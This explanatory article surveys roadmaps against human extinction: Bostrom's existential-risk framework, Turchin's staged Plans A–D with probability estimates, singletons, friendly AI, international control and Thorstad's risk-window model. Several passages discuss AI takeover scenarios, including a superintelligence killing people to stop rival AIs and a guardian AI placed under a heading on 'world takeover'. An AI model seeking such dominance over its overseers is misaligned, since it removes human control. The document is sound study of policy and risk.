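# Roadmaps for preventing human extinction: seed AI, worldwide monitoring and international control

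## What a plan against human extinction is

A plan against human extinction sets out what people should do so that humanity does not die out. Since about 2000, a small number of philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have written such plans, mostly to address technologies that were immature or did not yet exist at the time, such as engineered viruses, self-copying machines and artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any person. The fullest plans are *roadmaps*, which arrange measures in successive stages and provide fallbacks in case the early ones fail. They differ on who should act, but the same components recur: an AI that guards humanity, worldwide monitoring of dangerous research, and an international authority that can forbid a technology and send inspectors.

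### Extinction risk and existential risk

An extinction risk is a risk that every human being dies. *Existential risk* is a wider term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted misfortunes by how many people they affect and how badly they hurt each one. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and he defined it as one where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

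The second half of that definition includes disasters that need not kill anyone. A world government with surveillance good enough to defeat every revolt could permanently freeze human development while everyone stayed alive, and Bostrom counts that as existential. Disasters that humanity could eventually recover from do not qualify, however horrible, such as a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

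"Risk" here refers to what people have reason to believe at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Later physics showed that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk, because people can only decide on the best estimate they have. The published probabilities are also estimates in this sense, and there are no past human extinctions to check them against. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, cited the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent for extinction alone.

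### Four dangers

A genetically engineered virus could combine a long latency, during which carriers feel well and infect others, with a high death rate. Bostrom cites an Australian case as evidence that people might make such a virus even by accident. Researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice instead produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans. Bostrom found it more worrying that the researchers soon published their work in the open literature.

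Nuclear war is the oldest man-made danger, though even an all-out war might not kill everyone. Bostrom kept it on his list because the climatic effects of a large war are poorly understood, future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did, and the survivors of a collapsed civilisation might be as vulnerable to extinction as any other animal species.

The danger from AI comes from *superintelligence*, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to solve a mathematical problem. It converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing everyone, including the person who asked the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction.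 It might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

An asteroid would probably have to be more than one kilometre across to end human life, and more likely between three and ten. According to Bostrom, bodies of a kilometre or more hit Earth roughly once every half a million years.

Of these dangers, only an asteroid strike could happen without human involvement. Bostrom judged that man-made dangers are much larger than natural ones over the next century or two, mainly because humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but have no such record with the new technologies. He cautioned that a long run of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only ever find themselves on a planet where life has survived.

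### One danger at a time, or all of them

Many countermeasures deal with a single danger. NASA searches for asteroids that come near the Earth, and a rocket with a nuclear warhead might divert one found in time. Stocks of flu vaccine are another example. Bostrom thought that some of the lesser existential risks could be countered fairly cheaply this way, and suggested more money for asteroid surveys, a public watchdog to commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments, and rehearsals of emergency quarantine. These measures don't require agreement about the future of civilisation, and an asteroid survey is useful even if no one solves the problem of engineered viruses.

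Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, calls such measures "bottom-up" and points out that nobody can know whether a collection of them covers every danger, or covers each in the right proportion. (Alexey Turchin writes on existential risk and life extension, and his roadmap is the most complete of the early ones.) Bostrom's own catalogue has the same gap. He included an entry for "something unforeseen" in each of its four classes of disaster, and nobody can prepare a specific defence against that. Societies usually find out about unforeseen hazards by suffering them once or twice and then doing better, which is impossible after extinction.

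A general plan, which Turchin calls "top-down", is meant to reduce many risks at once, including risks that nobody has thought of yet. His examples are a beneficial superintelligence, survival bunkers, and the decision to give up dangerous technologies. These vary in how general they are. A bunker can protect its occupants from a catastrophe that nobody predicted, but Turchin concedes that bunkers, ships and Antarctic settlements would help in only a small range of catastrophes, such as a medium-sized asteroid impact or certain epidemics. A ban covers only the technologies that somebody has recognised as dangerous.

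Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, arrive before the weapons they are meant to counter. He named this *differential technological development*. He did not think a ban alone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

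### Why general plans tend to become plans for control

Turchin attributes most man-made catastrophes to a dangerous actor with access to a dangerous technology. The actor may be a terrorist who gets hold of a virus, a dictator who builds a doomsday machine, or a scientist who begins a reckless experiment. The actor need not be malicious, as in his example of an AI programmer who overestimates his ability to control what he has made. Prevention then means keeping dangerous actors away from dangerous technologies. This gets harder with time because progress makes the technologies cheaper and more powerful, and more people become able to use them.

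Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten dangerous technologies and a thousand actors who might misuse or mishandle each one. If each of the ten thousand pairings independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 percent a year. Doubling both the technologies and the actors gives forty thousand pairings and a yearly risk of nearly 4 percent, even though the risk from each pairing stays the same.

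Joy, who was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had already described what increases the number of actors. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology (the building of machines from individual molecules) and robotics to remove those obstacles, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought it would be within reach of small groups or even individuals. Self-replication makes the danger worse because a virus or a self-copying machine multiplies, while a bomb explodes only once. Bostrom later called a related worry the "vulnerable world hypothesis".

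Preventing extinction requires stricter control than most laws, which can tolerate some cheating. Bostrom remarked that imperfect enforcement may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where a few violators do limited harm, but a single breach could be fatal if the forbidden object is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Enforcement must therefore be nearly perfect. It must also be worldwide, because any country with looser rules becomes what Turchin calls a haven for the dangerous work. Inspectors must also look closely at what people are doing, since a laboratory making a harmless viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells for medical purposes) may be hard to tell from one making a dangerous flu strain. Joy wrote that verification is difficult exactly to the degree that forbidden and legitimate work look alike, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of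 privacy it would bring.

Turchin concludes that nearly every way of preventing catastrophe, if pursued far enough, leads to a global system of control that combines surveillance with some form of AI. He mentions exceptions. Differential development needs no global controller, and some writers hope that society's wisdom about new technologies could grow faster than the technologies themselves.

Turchin's scheme fits some dangers better than others. An asteroid has no actor behind it, so he assigns natural disasters a "zero actor" to keep them in the scheme. AI is also a poor fit. A vial of smallpox is reasonably safe with a responsible keeper, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous whoever built it, and might itself behave as an actor. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI reliably human values, so the agreement they propose binds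 everyone, including the United States and China, which would lead it.

### Singletons

Control on this scale could be held by what Bostrom (2006) calls a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* defines this as a world order with one "decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

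A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom even allows for a singleton without a central office, if everyone came to follow one moral code that rewarded compliance and punished deviation. The concept is thus broader than world government, but a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton's inhabitants could pursue quite different aims, as citizens of a liberal state do, and they could elect the people who run it.

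All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that each side would prefer to end but neither dares to leave. But a bad singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, shelter its refugees or set it a better example. An ordinary arms treaty falls well short of a singleton because the states that sign it still tax their citizens and command their armies, even though its inspectors may enter certain buildings and count certain objects.

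### The components

Four components recur in the roadmaps, and each has its own job.

- A *seed AI* is an initial AI, weaker than its successors, that can improve its own design repeatedly, and its job is to reach superintelligence from a starting point that human programmers can manage.
- *Friendly AI* is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay so as it changes itself, and its job in these plans is to stop all the other extinction risks.
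- *Worldwide monitoring* means watching dangerous research and the people able to misuse it, wherever they are, and its job is to reveal a catastrophe in preparation while there is still time to step in.
- *International control* is an agreement between states to limit a dangerous technology, with inspection and enforcement, and its job is to make the prohibition hold in every country at once.

The idea behind seed AI is the oldest of these in the literature on machines. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly far surpass human intelligence.

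### From Joy to the treaty drafts

An early proposal for international control was the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an American proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, which the United Nations never adopted. Plans against extinction in general came later. In April 2000 Joy called for relinquishment, meaning that humanity should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and for verification on an unprecedented scale. Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the category of existential risk and asked for a framework for international action. In 2004 the jurist Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, and Turchin credits him with bringing legal and economic remedies to the subject. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in an Oxford collection on global catastrophic risks in 2008, and Turchin cites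 it for the idea that a friendly superintelligence could stop every other existential risk. In 2015 Turchin gathered around a hundred such ideas, some of them from readers of the web forum LessWrong, into one map of plans with fallbacks. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft agreement to halt the advance towards superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reported that the group, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Both documents mainly concern one technology, so by Turchin's classification they are closer to specific remedies than to general plans, but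 they describe how control would work in far more detail than earlier writers did.

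## Turchin's roadmap: plans, stages and estimates

Turchin (2014), in *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, drew his roadmap as a single crowded chart, which he kept revising until 2017. Turchin (2015), in *Roadmap*, a LessWrong post, offered 50 dollars for each suggested way of preventing extinction that the chart lacked, up to ten prizes. He rejected a proposal to push Mars into a warmer orbit because the technology for moving planets would itself be dangerous, and he paid for the advice to replace "robust" with "resilient". By his own count, 21 ideas on the chart came from the public.

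Turchin thought that arranging ideas in a grid helps people find new ones. *AGI Safety Solutions Map*, a companion chart that expands the part of the roadmap about friendly AI, argues that any systematic layout creates "free cells", which someone can then try to fill. He ran no contest for *A Map Typology of Human Extinction Risks*, his chart of the dangers, because prizes might encourage people to be too creative in thinking up new dangers.

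But almost any plan can be laid out in a grid. In the discussion of *A Map Causal Structure of a Global Catastrophe*, another chart in the series, one reader asked whether such a drawing would be convincing if it came from someone who wanted everybody to live like the Amish, with boxes for rejecting technology and turning to God. The objection is fair, and it applies to the roadmap too, because drawing one box after another implies that the first step leads to the second without explaining why. The chart is best read as an inventory. Turchin's reasons, where he gives any, are in his 2018 paper and his replies to readers.

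### Plans A to D, and the bad plans

The lettering follows the practice in nuclear safety engineering of preparing a Plan B in case Plan A fails. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, and Plan C is to leave information about humanity for whoever comes next. Plan D is a collection of improbable ideas.

Turchin ranks the plans by how close they come to the root of the problem. For nuclear war, Plan A would be to prevent the war, Plan B to shoot down the missiles, and Plan C to shelter civilians. Starting at the root leaves the later plans available if the first one fails. He admits that the plan nearest the root isn't always the most practical. Fertilising the ocean to absorb carbon may be easier than cutting emissions, which requires many countries to agree, but a government that openly chose fertilisation would discourage efforts to cut emissions. For extinction,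 he thinks ranking the plans by practicality gives the same order, because preventing a catastrophe is simpler and more likely to work than surviving one. He still wants people to prepare all the plans at once, since nobody can start building a refuge after prevention has failed.

Plan B has three branches: making civilisation more resilient, settling space, and hiding. Turchin's preferred hiding places are old nuclear submarines. He and a co-author worked out eight versions of a submarine refuge, costing $1 million to $100 billion and taking 5 to 30 years to prepare. In the 2015 discussion, he agreed with a reader that shelters should suit the most likely disasters. He thought people could build refuges against pandemics and nuclear war, but not against AI or nanotechnology.

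Plan C would bury engraved metal disks and frozen DNA near the Moon's poles, with beacons designed to last tens of millions of years. If another civilisation arose on Earth, it might find them and revive humans. Plan D includes asking aliens for help and, in case the world is a computer simulation, negotiating with whoever runs it.

The "bad plans" are those that Turchin expects to make catastrophe more likely. They include depopulation, a return to life without advanced technology, control of dangerous thoughts through brain implants, and an end to research on extinction risks. The boundary is not always clear. Turchin lists using a small catastrophe to prevent a larger one as a bad plan, but the same chart also includes a small catastrophe that helps to unite humanity as a variant of Plan A, under a heading he marked "(bad plan?)".

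### Five steps, two of them dated

Every plan passes through the same steps.

1. Researchers work out what the risks are and develop a theory of prevention.
2. Supporters promote the plan, raise money and build what it will need.
3. Governments or others put low-tech measures in place, such as bans and video surveillance.
4. They add high-tech measures, which should end most of the risks but may bring risks of their own.
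5. Civilisation reaches "indestructibility", a state in which the probability of a global catastrophe is almost zero.

Turchin separates the third step from the fourth because low-tech measures cost less and can start sooner, so they protect people for longer. But their reach is limited, and new technology may make them obsolete.

The third step on the chart runs from 2025 to 2050, and the fourth from 2050 to 2100. The dates come from a model of history in which technology grows exponentially and strong AI arrives around 2050. Turchin acknowledged in 2015 that the model could be badly wrong and listed alternatives, including slow linear growth and a mid-century collapse of production and population.

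One reader of the 2015 post advised Turchin to drop the dates. The reader argued that AI might arrive much sooner or much later than the chart implied, with large effects on everything else, and that specific years convey false confidence. The reader suggested sorting measures by how many advances they still need, from those that can begin now, to those that need foundations first, to those that depend on technology nobody can forecast. Turchin called the point "really important", but the 2017 edition still includes the years.

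Turchin's low-tech defences are supposed to hold for a generation while others build the high-tech ones. The AI Futures Project's date for superintelligence, if nothing delays it, is 2030, only five years into a step that Turchin expected to last twenty-five. If superintelligence arrived then, the order of the steps might still be right, but a world authority would have almost no time to form.

### The international control column

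International control begins with research: a full list of risks, models of how they might unfold, a general theory of safety, and the study of biases that distort how people judge the risks. The second step on Turchin's chart is social support, which means lobbying, street protests, political parties, fundraising and education. Neither step requires anyone's permission, and most of the work would be easy to reverse.

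Coercion begins at the third step. A "super-UN", a United Nations with a new role and wider powers, would pass international law on extinction risks and set up an agency for each major danger. It would also scan the internet, watch the Earth from space and run inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The 2015 discussion gives some idea of what the law might contain. A reader proposed executing anyone who caused a catastrophe, along with their families. Turchin replied that the threat would add little because such people would die in the catastrophe anyway, and that a useful law would have to punish them for raising the risk. The reader pointed out that the makers of a biological weapon might immunise themselves first. Turchin then sketched a first article under which anyone who raised the risk, "consciously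 or unconsciously", would go to jail. Read literally, this would criminalise a scientist who misjudged an experiment's danger, even if the experiment caused no harm.

Technology bans belong to the same step. Governments would freeze dangerous projects, confine the remaining work to a few controlled research centres, and bury the rest under "piles of bureaucracy", an idea Turchin took from the contest. He was more sceptical of buying up dangerous materials. When a reader suggested cornering the uranium market, he answered that higher prices would increase supply and that uranium can be extracted from seawater. He thought it better to hire the experts, as the United States did in the 1990s with Russian scientists who had worked on secret biological weapons.

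A worldwide risk-prevention authority would enforce the bans. In the chart, it has a police force for extinction risks, with a rapid-response centre, worldwide video surveillance, emergency robots, and an expert system built on *narrow AI* (AI made for one kind of task).

In the fourth step, the authority would acquire "active shields", technological defences that work somewhat like an immune system. A bioshield would detect and fight new diseases, a nanoshield would fight self-copying machines, and other shields would deal with asteroids and rival AIs. The column ends with the peaceful unification of the planet.

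Elsewhere on the chart, Turchin calls for high-speed technological development so that humanity passes quickly through its most dangerous period. This is compatible with bans only if the authority can tell in advance which technologies to speed up and which to ban, and the chart has no rule for deciding this.

Some readers objected to the whole direction of the column. One listed common failures of social systems, such as arms races and the overuse of shared resources, and Turchin answered that he did not know how to fix them "without having control of most of the world". The reader found that idea extremely dangerous and asked him to think about how local communities could become more resilient. The two also discussed whether risk control could work without a centre, as Bitcoin works without a central bank. The reader replied that scientists anywhere can predict which research is dangerous,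 but that enforcement means changing what other people can do, which seems to need a central power. Something would then have to stop that power from causing a catastrophe itself. Another reader said that all centralisation comes from conceit, because planners believe they know enough to block what other people want to try.

In 2018 Turchin conceded part of this. He wrote that large institutions often predict badly and so tend to use too much force, whereas someone who sees a danger earlier can deal with it more gently. This helps his case only if a world authority would predict dangers better than existing governments do. He hoped AI would provide that foresight, but international control would then depend on AI, the technology it most needs to regulate.

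### The friendly AI column

The friendly AI column is shorter. It starts with studying and promoting the theory of friendly AI, raising money, and slowing other AI projects. The next step is a "solid" theory, including an account of what humans value and of how a machine should make decisions. The practical work that follows consists of narrow AI, computer emulations of human minds, ways of loading values into a machine, and spreading the theory to every AI developer.

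The last box is superintelligence, reached through a *hard takeoff*, a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. On Turchin's chart, the resulting machine is the dominant force on Earth and ends suffering, involuntary death and existential risks. The same box includes the AI Nanny, a far more limited guardian. The 2017 edition has no step for a seed AI, even though some weaker system would have to begin the rise. The chart therefore doesn't show how the programmers get from tools they understand to a machine that outperforms them, which is the part of the plan that most needs explaining.

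In the 2018 version, Turchin makes slowing other actors' creation of strong AI a separate stage, directly before takeoff. On the chart, it had stood beside fundraising and looked like advocacy. Now it looks more like something the leading project, or a government behind it, would do to hold rivals back while the project finishes.

This column also lacks the fallbacks that the rest of the roadmap depends on. Turchin notes that people could build a world-governing superintelligence only once. If its goals were wrong, it would prevent anyone from building a better one and might cause extinction, whereas people usually survive a failed treaty and can negotiate another.

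### From a parallel option to "world takeover"

In the 2015 version, friendly AI was one of several parallel branches of Plan A, alongside monitoring, resilience and space colonies. Turchin expected the strongest branches to merge as governments came to rely on computers and AI took over the work of a world government. By the 2017 edition, he had moved resilience and space colonies down to Plan B and put friendly AI under the heading "World takeover and strong global control", which also includes unification through world war and blackmail with a doomsday weapon.

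The 2018 paper keeps the new heading and explains it. Turchin divides the ways of achieving global control into peaceful and revolutionary, and considers the revolutionary ones riskier from the outset. An AI that took over the world would have to be a military AI at some stage. It would also have to work on the first attempt, which he considers very unlikely.

He therefore prefers a slower route. People would first raise awareness of the risks, build up international cooperation, and set up decentralised monitoring by citizens and professionals. A super-UN based on world democracy would follow. Later, an AI Nanny would help it by conducting surveillance and predicting global risks. This AI would not improve itself or reach superintelligence.

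This preference is in tension with other claims in the paper. Turchin calls AI the biggest existential risk and international cooperation "ineffective to fight it". He says international control suits short time horizons or a stagnating world, while AI is better at controlling an "exponentially exploding future", which he expects. He also believes a global superintelligence would give the most stable protection in the long run. Given these claims, the super-UN looks like a temporary arrangement. The best argument for it is that its early mistakes would be easier to correct, and he could have made that argument without claiming that it would work better.

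The post *Plan B in AI Safety approach* also favours limits on AI, but on the bleaker premise that nobody will work out how to align a superintelligence in time, partly because dangerous AI may appear by 2030. It proposes restricting what AI can do by giving it few uses, monitoring it from within and confining it behind several layers of barriers.

### The estimates of 2015

In 2015, Turchin assigned each plan a percentage based on his own judgement rather than on a model or past cases.

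| Plan | Chance of success | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| International control | 10% | It needs no fundamentally new invention, but nations unite badly, and a centralised system can fail |
| Decentralised monitoring | 10% | It depends on new and slightly utopian forms of organisation |
| Friendly AI | 10% | It may be impossible, carries its own risks, and comes too late to stop earlier disasters |
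| Greater resilience | 1% | It mostly helps the other plans |
| Space colonies | 1% | They are not possible soon and give no protection from a hostile AI |
| Shelters | 1% | Large ones are expensive and easy to destroy, and small ones are vulnerable |
| Plans C and D | 0.001% | Their chances are almost symbolic |

By 2018 Turchin had reduced the list to three estimates: 10 percent for "some version of Plan A", 1 percent for Plan B and less than 0.01 percent for Plan C.

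Each figure in both sets is the probability that a plan would prevent a global catastrophe if the catastrophe were otherwise certain and nobody carried out any other plan. The 10 percent for international control therefore means a one-in-ten chance of saving a world that would otherwise be destroyed, not a ten-percentage-point reduction in humanity's actual risk.

Turchin does not calculate the chance that at least one of the six larger plans would succeed. If people carried out all six and each succeeded or failed independently of the rest, that chance would be about 29 percent (1 − 0.9³ × 0.99³) on these figures.

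However, the plans should not be treated as independent, because the same events would defeat several of them. If the great powers cannot cooperate, there will be no super-UN, and slowing rival AI projects will also be harder. A nuclear war in the next few years could end work on every branch of Plan A. Some plans also interfere with each other. Turchin gives the example that giving up dangerous technology would prevent space colonisation. A badly built AI could also destroy everything, including the super-UN.

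The combined chance still lies between 10 and 33 percent, provided that running the plans side by side doesn't change their individual chances. It is 10 percent if the same obstacles would defeat every plan, so that the weaker plans succeed only in worlds where the strongest does too. If no two plans could succeed in the same world, their chances add up to 33 percent. Conflicts between plans could lower the individual chances and push the combined chance below 10 percent.

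None of these results comes near what Turchin hoped for. In 2015 he cited estimates that put the probability of a global catastrophe before 2100 at 50 percent, and he hoped the most effective plan would lower it by an order of magnitude, to about 5 percent. That would take a success rate of 90 percent. A success rate of 29 percent would lower the risk to about 35 percent.

### When a plan does more harm than good

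The condition that catastrophe is otherwise certain also implies that no plan can make matters worse, so even a reckless one is worth trying if it has any chance at all. In reality, humanity might survive without a plan, and a plan could itself destroy it. Turchin lists such "collateral global risks" among the things to weigh in choosing a plan. His examples are a world government that becomes a stupid and risky dictatorship and a friendly AI project that starts a war between AIs. He does not estimate how likely such outcomes are.

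A second calculation, also not his, works out how large that probability can be before a plan stops being worthwhile. Let P be the probability of catastrophe without the plan, s the chance that the plan saves a world that was otherwise doomed, and c the chance that it ruins a world that was otherwise safe. Without the plan the risk is P. With it the risk is P(1 − s) + (1 − P)c. The plan lowers the risk only if

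P·s > (1 − P)·c.

If P is 50 percent, fifty of a hundred possible worlds are doomed, and a plan with s = 10 percent saves five of them. It breaks even if it ruins five of the fifty safe worlds, so the highest acceptable c is 10 percent. If P is 20 percent, the same plan saves two of the twenty doomed worlds and breaks even if it ruins two of the eighty safe ones, so the highest acceptable c is 2.5 percent. If P is 25 percent, Bostrom's lower limit for the probability of an existential disaster, the highest acceptable c is about 3.3 percent.

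The safer the world already is, the less danger a plan can add and still be worth carrying out. Two people who agree on everything about a super-UN, including its chances of succeeding and of going wrong, can reasonably disagree about whether to build it because one thinks the world is already in greater danger.

The formula also helps explain why Turchin sees value in shelters despite their 1 percent estimate. He thinks submarine refuges would add no new risks, so their c is zero. If P is 20 percent, a shelter plan lowers the total risk by 0.2 percentage points. International control, with its 10 percent estimate, does better only if its own c is below 2.25 percent, which is hard to know for a world police force that does not exist yet.

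Turchin preferred the phrase "human extinction risks" to Bostrom's broader category because he found it clearer. He defined preventing extinction as ensuring that at least several humans are alive at any given time, though he conceded that this was not the best possible definition. By that standard, a permanent world dictatorship that kept people alive would be a success, whereas Bostrom's category includes it among the risks. Surveillance and a world authority therefore look much safer under Turchin's definition than under Bostrom's.

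Turchin argued in 2015 that "some plan is better than no plan at all". This is hard to dispute as advice to write plans down and improve them, since putting a chart on a website does no damage. But he also expected that carrying out the plan would delay a catastrophe or make it less likely, and the inequality shows that this is not guaranteed. A reader of the 2015 post asked him to show, next to each plan, the new risks that its failure would create. Turchin answered that red boxes beneath one branch of Plan A already did this, but those boxes had no probabilities attached.

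### A plan with no one to carry it out

Turchin ends his 2018 paper with a list of shortcomings, the most serious of which is that "the suggested plan has no agent". The plan describes what humanity as a whole could do, but humanity is not united, and individuals and states have to find their own places in it. The international community has not accepted any such plan, and people who study extinction risk do not agree on which plan is best or how to pay for it.

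The recent treaty drafts do name their agents, but only for the control of AI.

Turchin thought the most complete plan that anyone was actually pursuing was Elon Musk's. As of 2018 it consisted of OpenAI and brain implants to deal with AI, electric cars and solar power to deal with climate and resources, and a colony of a million people on Mars as the fallback. The parts shared money and technology. Turchin also reported Bostrom's misgivings about openness as a route to safe AI, and the objection that a Martian colony would be expensive, fragile and useful against few dangers. Musk's plan still shows that when no one is responsible for carrying out a whole roadmap, people with resources choose the parts they like, and their choices become the plan whether or not the parts fit together.

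This does little harm in the early stages, when one group can study friendly AI while another lobbies for a treaty and a third equips a submarine. The plans begin to exclude each other when one of them requires control over the whole Earth. Turchin's candidates for holding that control include a super-UN, an AI, an alliance of strong nations, a single country and a team of hackers. He calls the question of who should hold it a major global risk itself, because many of those who want the power might start a world war to get it. A roadmap that makes global control a condition of survival also gives each of them a reason to act before the others. Turchin wrote that he had no simple answer and hoped that peaceful integration would prevail.

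## The risk window: is the danger temporary?

In his chart, Turchin calls for technological development fast enough to "quickly pass risk window". A *risk window* is a period of unusually high extinction risk, after which the risk falls to a low level and stays there. Roadmaps usually rest on the assumption that humanity is living in one, and this assumption determines how long their emergency measures have to work. People might accept a world police force for fifty years but refuse a permanent one.

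In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a history common to many planets, in which intelligent life discovers science, quickly builds "world-altering contrivances", and then either limits their use or perishes. He called the dangerous period the "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit later wrote of a "hinge of history", an especially influential time, and thought that humanity could get through its most dangerous period within a few centuries if it acted wisely. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He calls the condition that would follow the dangerous period *existential security*, in which existential risk is low and stays low.

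Sagan suggested that his history "might be" familiar on other worlds. Nobody has observed a civilisation get through the danger he described, so the belief that the danger will pass needs other support. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there is very little support for this belief.

### State risks and step risks

Whether hurrying through a risk window helps depends on how the danger accumulates. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished *state risks*, which come from being in a vulnerable condition and grow with the time spent there, from *step risks*, which people incur once by making a transition. Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

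Asteroids are a clear case of state risk. The chance of a large impact in two centuries is about twice the chance in one, whatever people do in the meantime. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that all natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. That is about 0.01 percent a century, which is too small to justify hurrying.

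Nuclear deterrence is a state risk for as long as rival states keep their arsenals. If, for illustration, the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the total chance would be about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. The actual risk varies, jumping during a crisis and changing with the weapons each side has. Deploying a new missile or dismantling an old one is a step that carries its own danger.

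The danger from AI could be a step risk or a state risk, depending on what the first superintelligence does. It is a step risk if that one system determines the outcome. If its goals are good, it might remove the other dangers, and if they are bad, there may be no second attempt. But if the first superintelligence cannot stop other people from building more, every later project is a further step, and the world is in a vulnerable state as long as anyone might take one.

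A roadmap that relies on a superintelligence to end nuclear and biological danger trades several state risks, which add up over time, for a single step risk, which comes from the transition itself. Hurrying reduces exposure to the state risks but leaves less time to prepare for the step risk.

### Why high risk can make survival worth less

Thorstad's argument is aimed at people who believe both that existential risk this century is very high (he uses a figure of 20 percent) and that reducing it has astronomical value because the future could be so long. He shows that the first belief undermines the second unless the risk later falls.

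In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, this comes to 4v. At 0.1 percent it comes to 999v.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The probability of extinction this century falls by f·r. If this prevents extinction, they gain the present century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The benefit is therefore f·r × v/r, or f·v, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half of one century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When risk is high, the effort is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but there is less to save because another catastrophe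 will probably follow.

Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the larger value. One is to assume that later centuries are better than this one. If their value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. Another is to assume that people can lower the risk in every future century. A permanent 10 percent cut is worth only five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45v. Even the larger cut has limited value because the remaining risk of 2 percent a century would still end humanity after about fifty centuries on average.

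The change that works best is a time of perils. Let the risk be r for N centuries and a much lower r₂ afterwards. The expected value of the future becomes

[1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − r₂)/r₂.

This is a weighted average of the value of a permanently dangerous world and the value of a safe one. The weight on the safe world, (1 − r)^N, is the chance of surviving the window. The following example uses Thorstad's formula but is not his own. It assumes a risk of 20 percent per century during the window and 0.1 percent per century after it.

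| Length of the window | Chance of surviving it | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 641v |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 111v |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4v |

With a window of fifty centuries, the safe world beyond it adds almost nothing, because humanity is very unlikely to survive long enough to reach it. Even with a window of two centuries, the future is worth 65v instead of 641v if the risk afterwards falls only to 1 percent a century. So a roadmap justified by the value of the vast future depends on both a short window and a lasting fall in risk.

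Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 percent chance of dying each day, one for a single weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they have more reason to make their remaining days good.

The value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk follows the same pattern. On the figures in the example, it is 16v for a window of two centuries, 2.8v for ten and 0.1v for fifty. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries of value for the first case, but his formula and table give 16. The larger number belongs to a later risk of 0.01 percent.)

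Thorstad's argument still leaves some reasons to act. He accepts that a few measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive now. His calculation also covers only an effort to lower the risk for one century, whereas the roadmaps are meant to end the risk window. In the example, shortening the window from ten centuries to two would be worth 530v, far more than the 2.8v from a 10 percent cut in risk. Thorstad wrote that he knew of no proposed intervention that could eliminate existential risk for all time. The guardian AI and the world authority are meant to do nearly that, so their supporters have to show that they would work and keep working.

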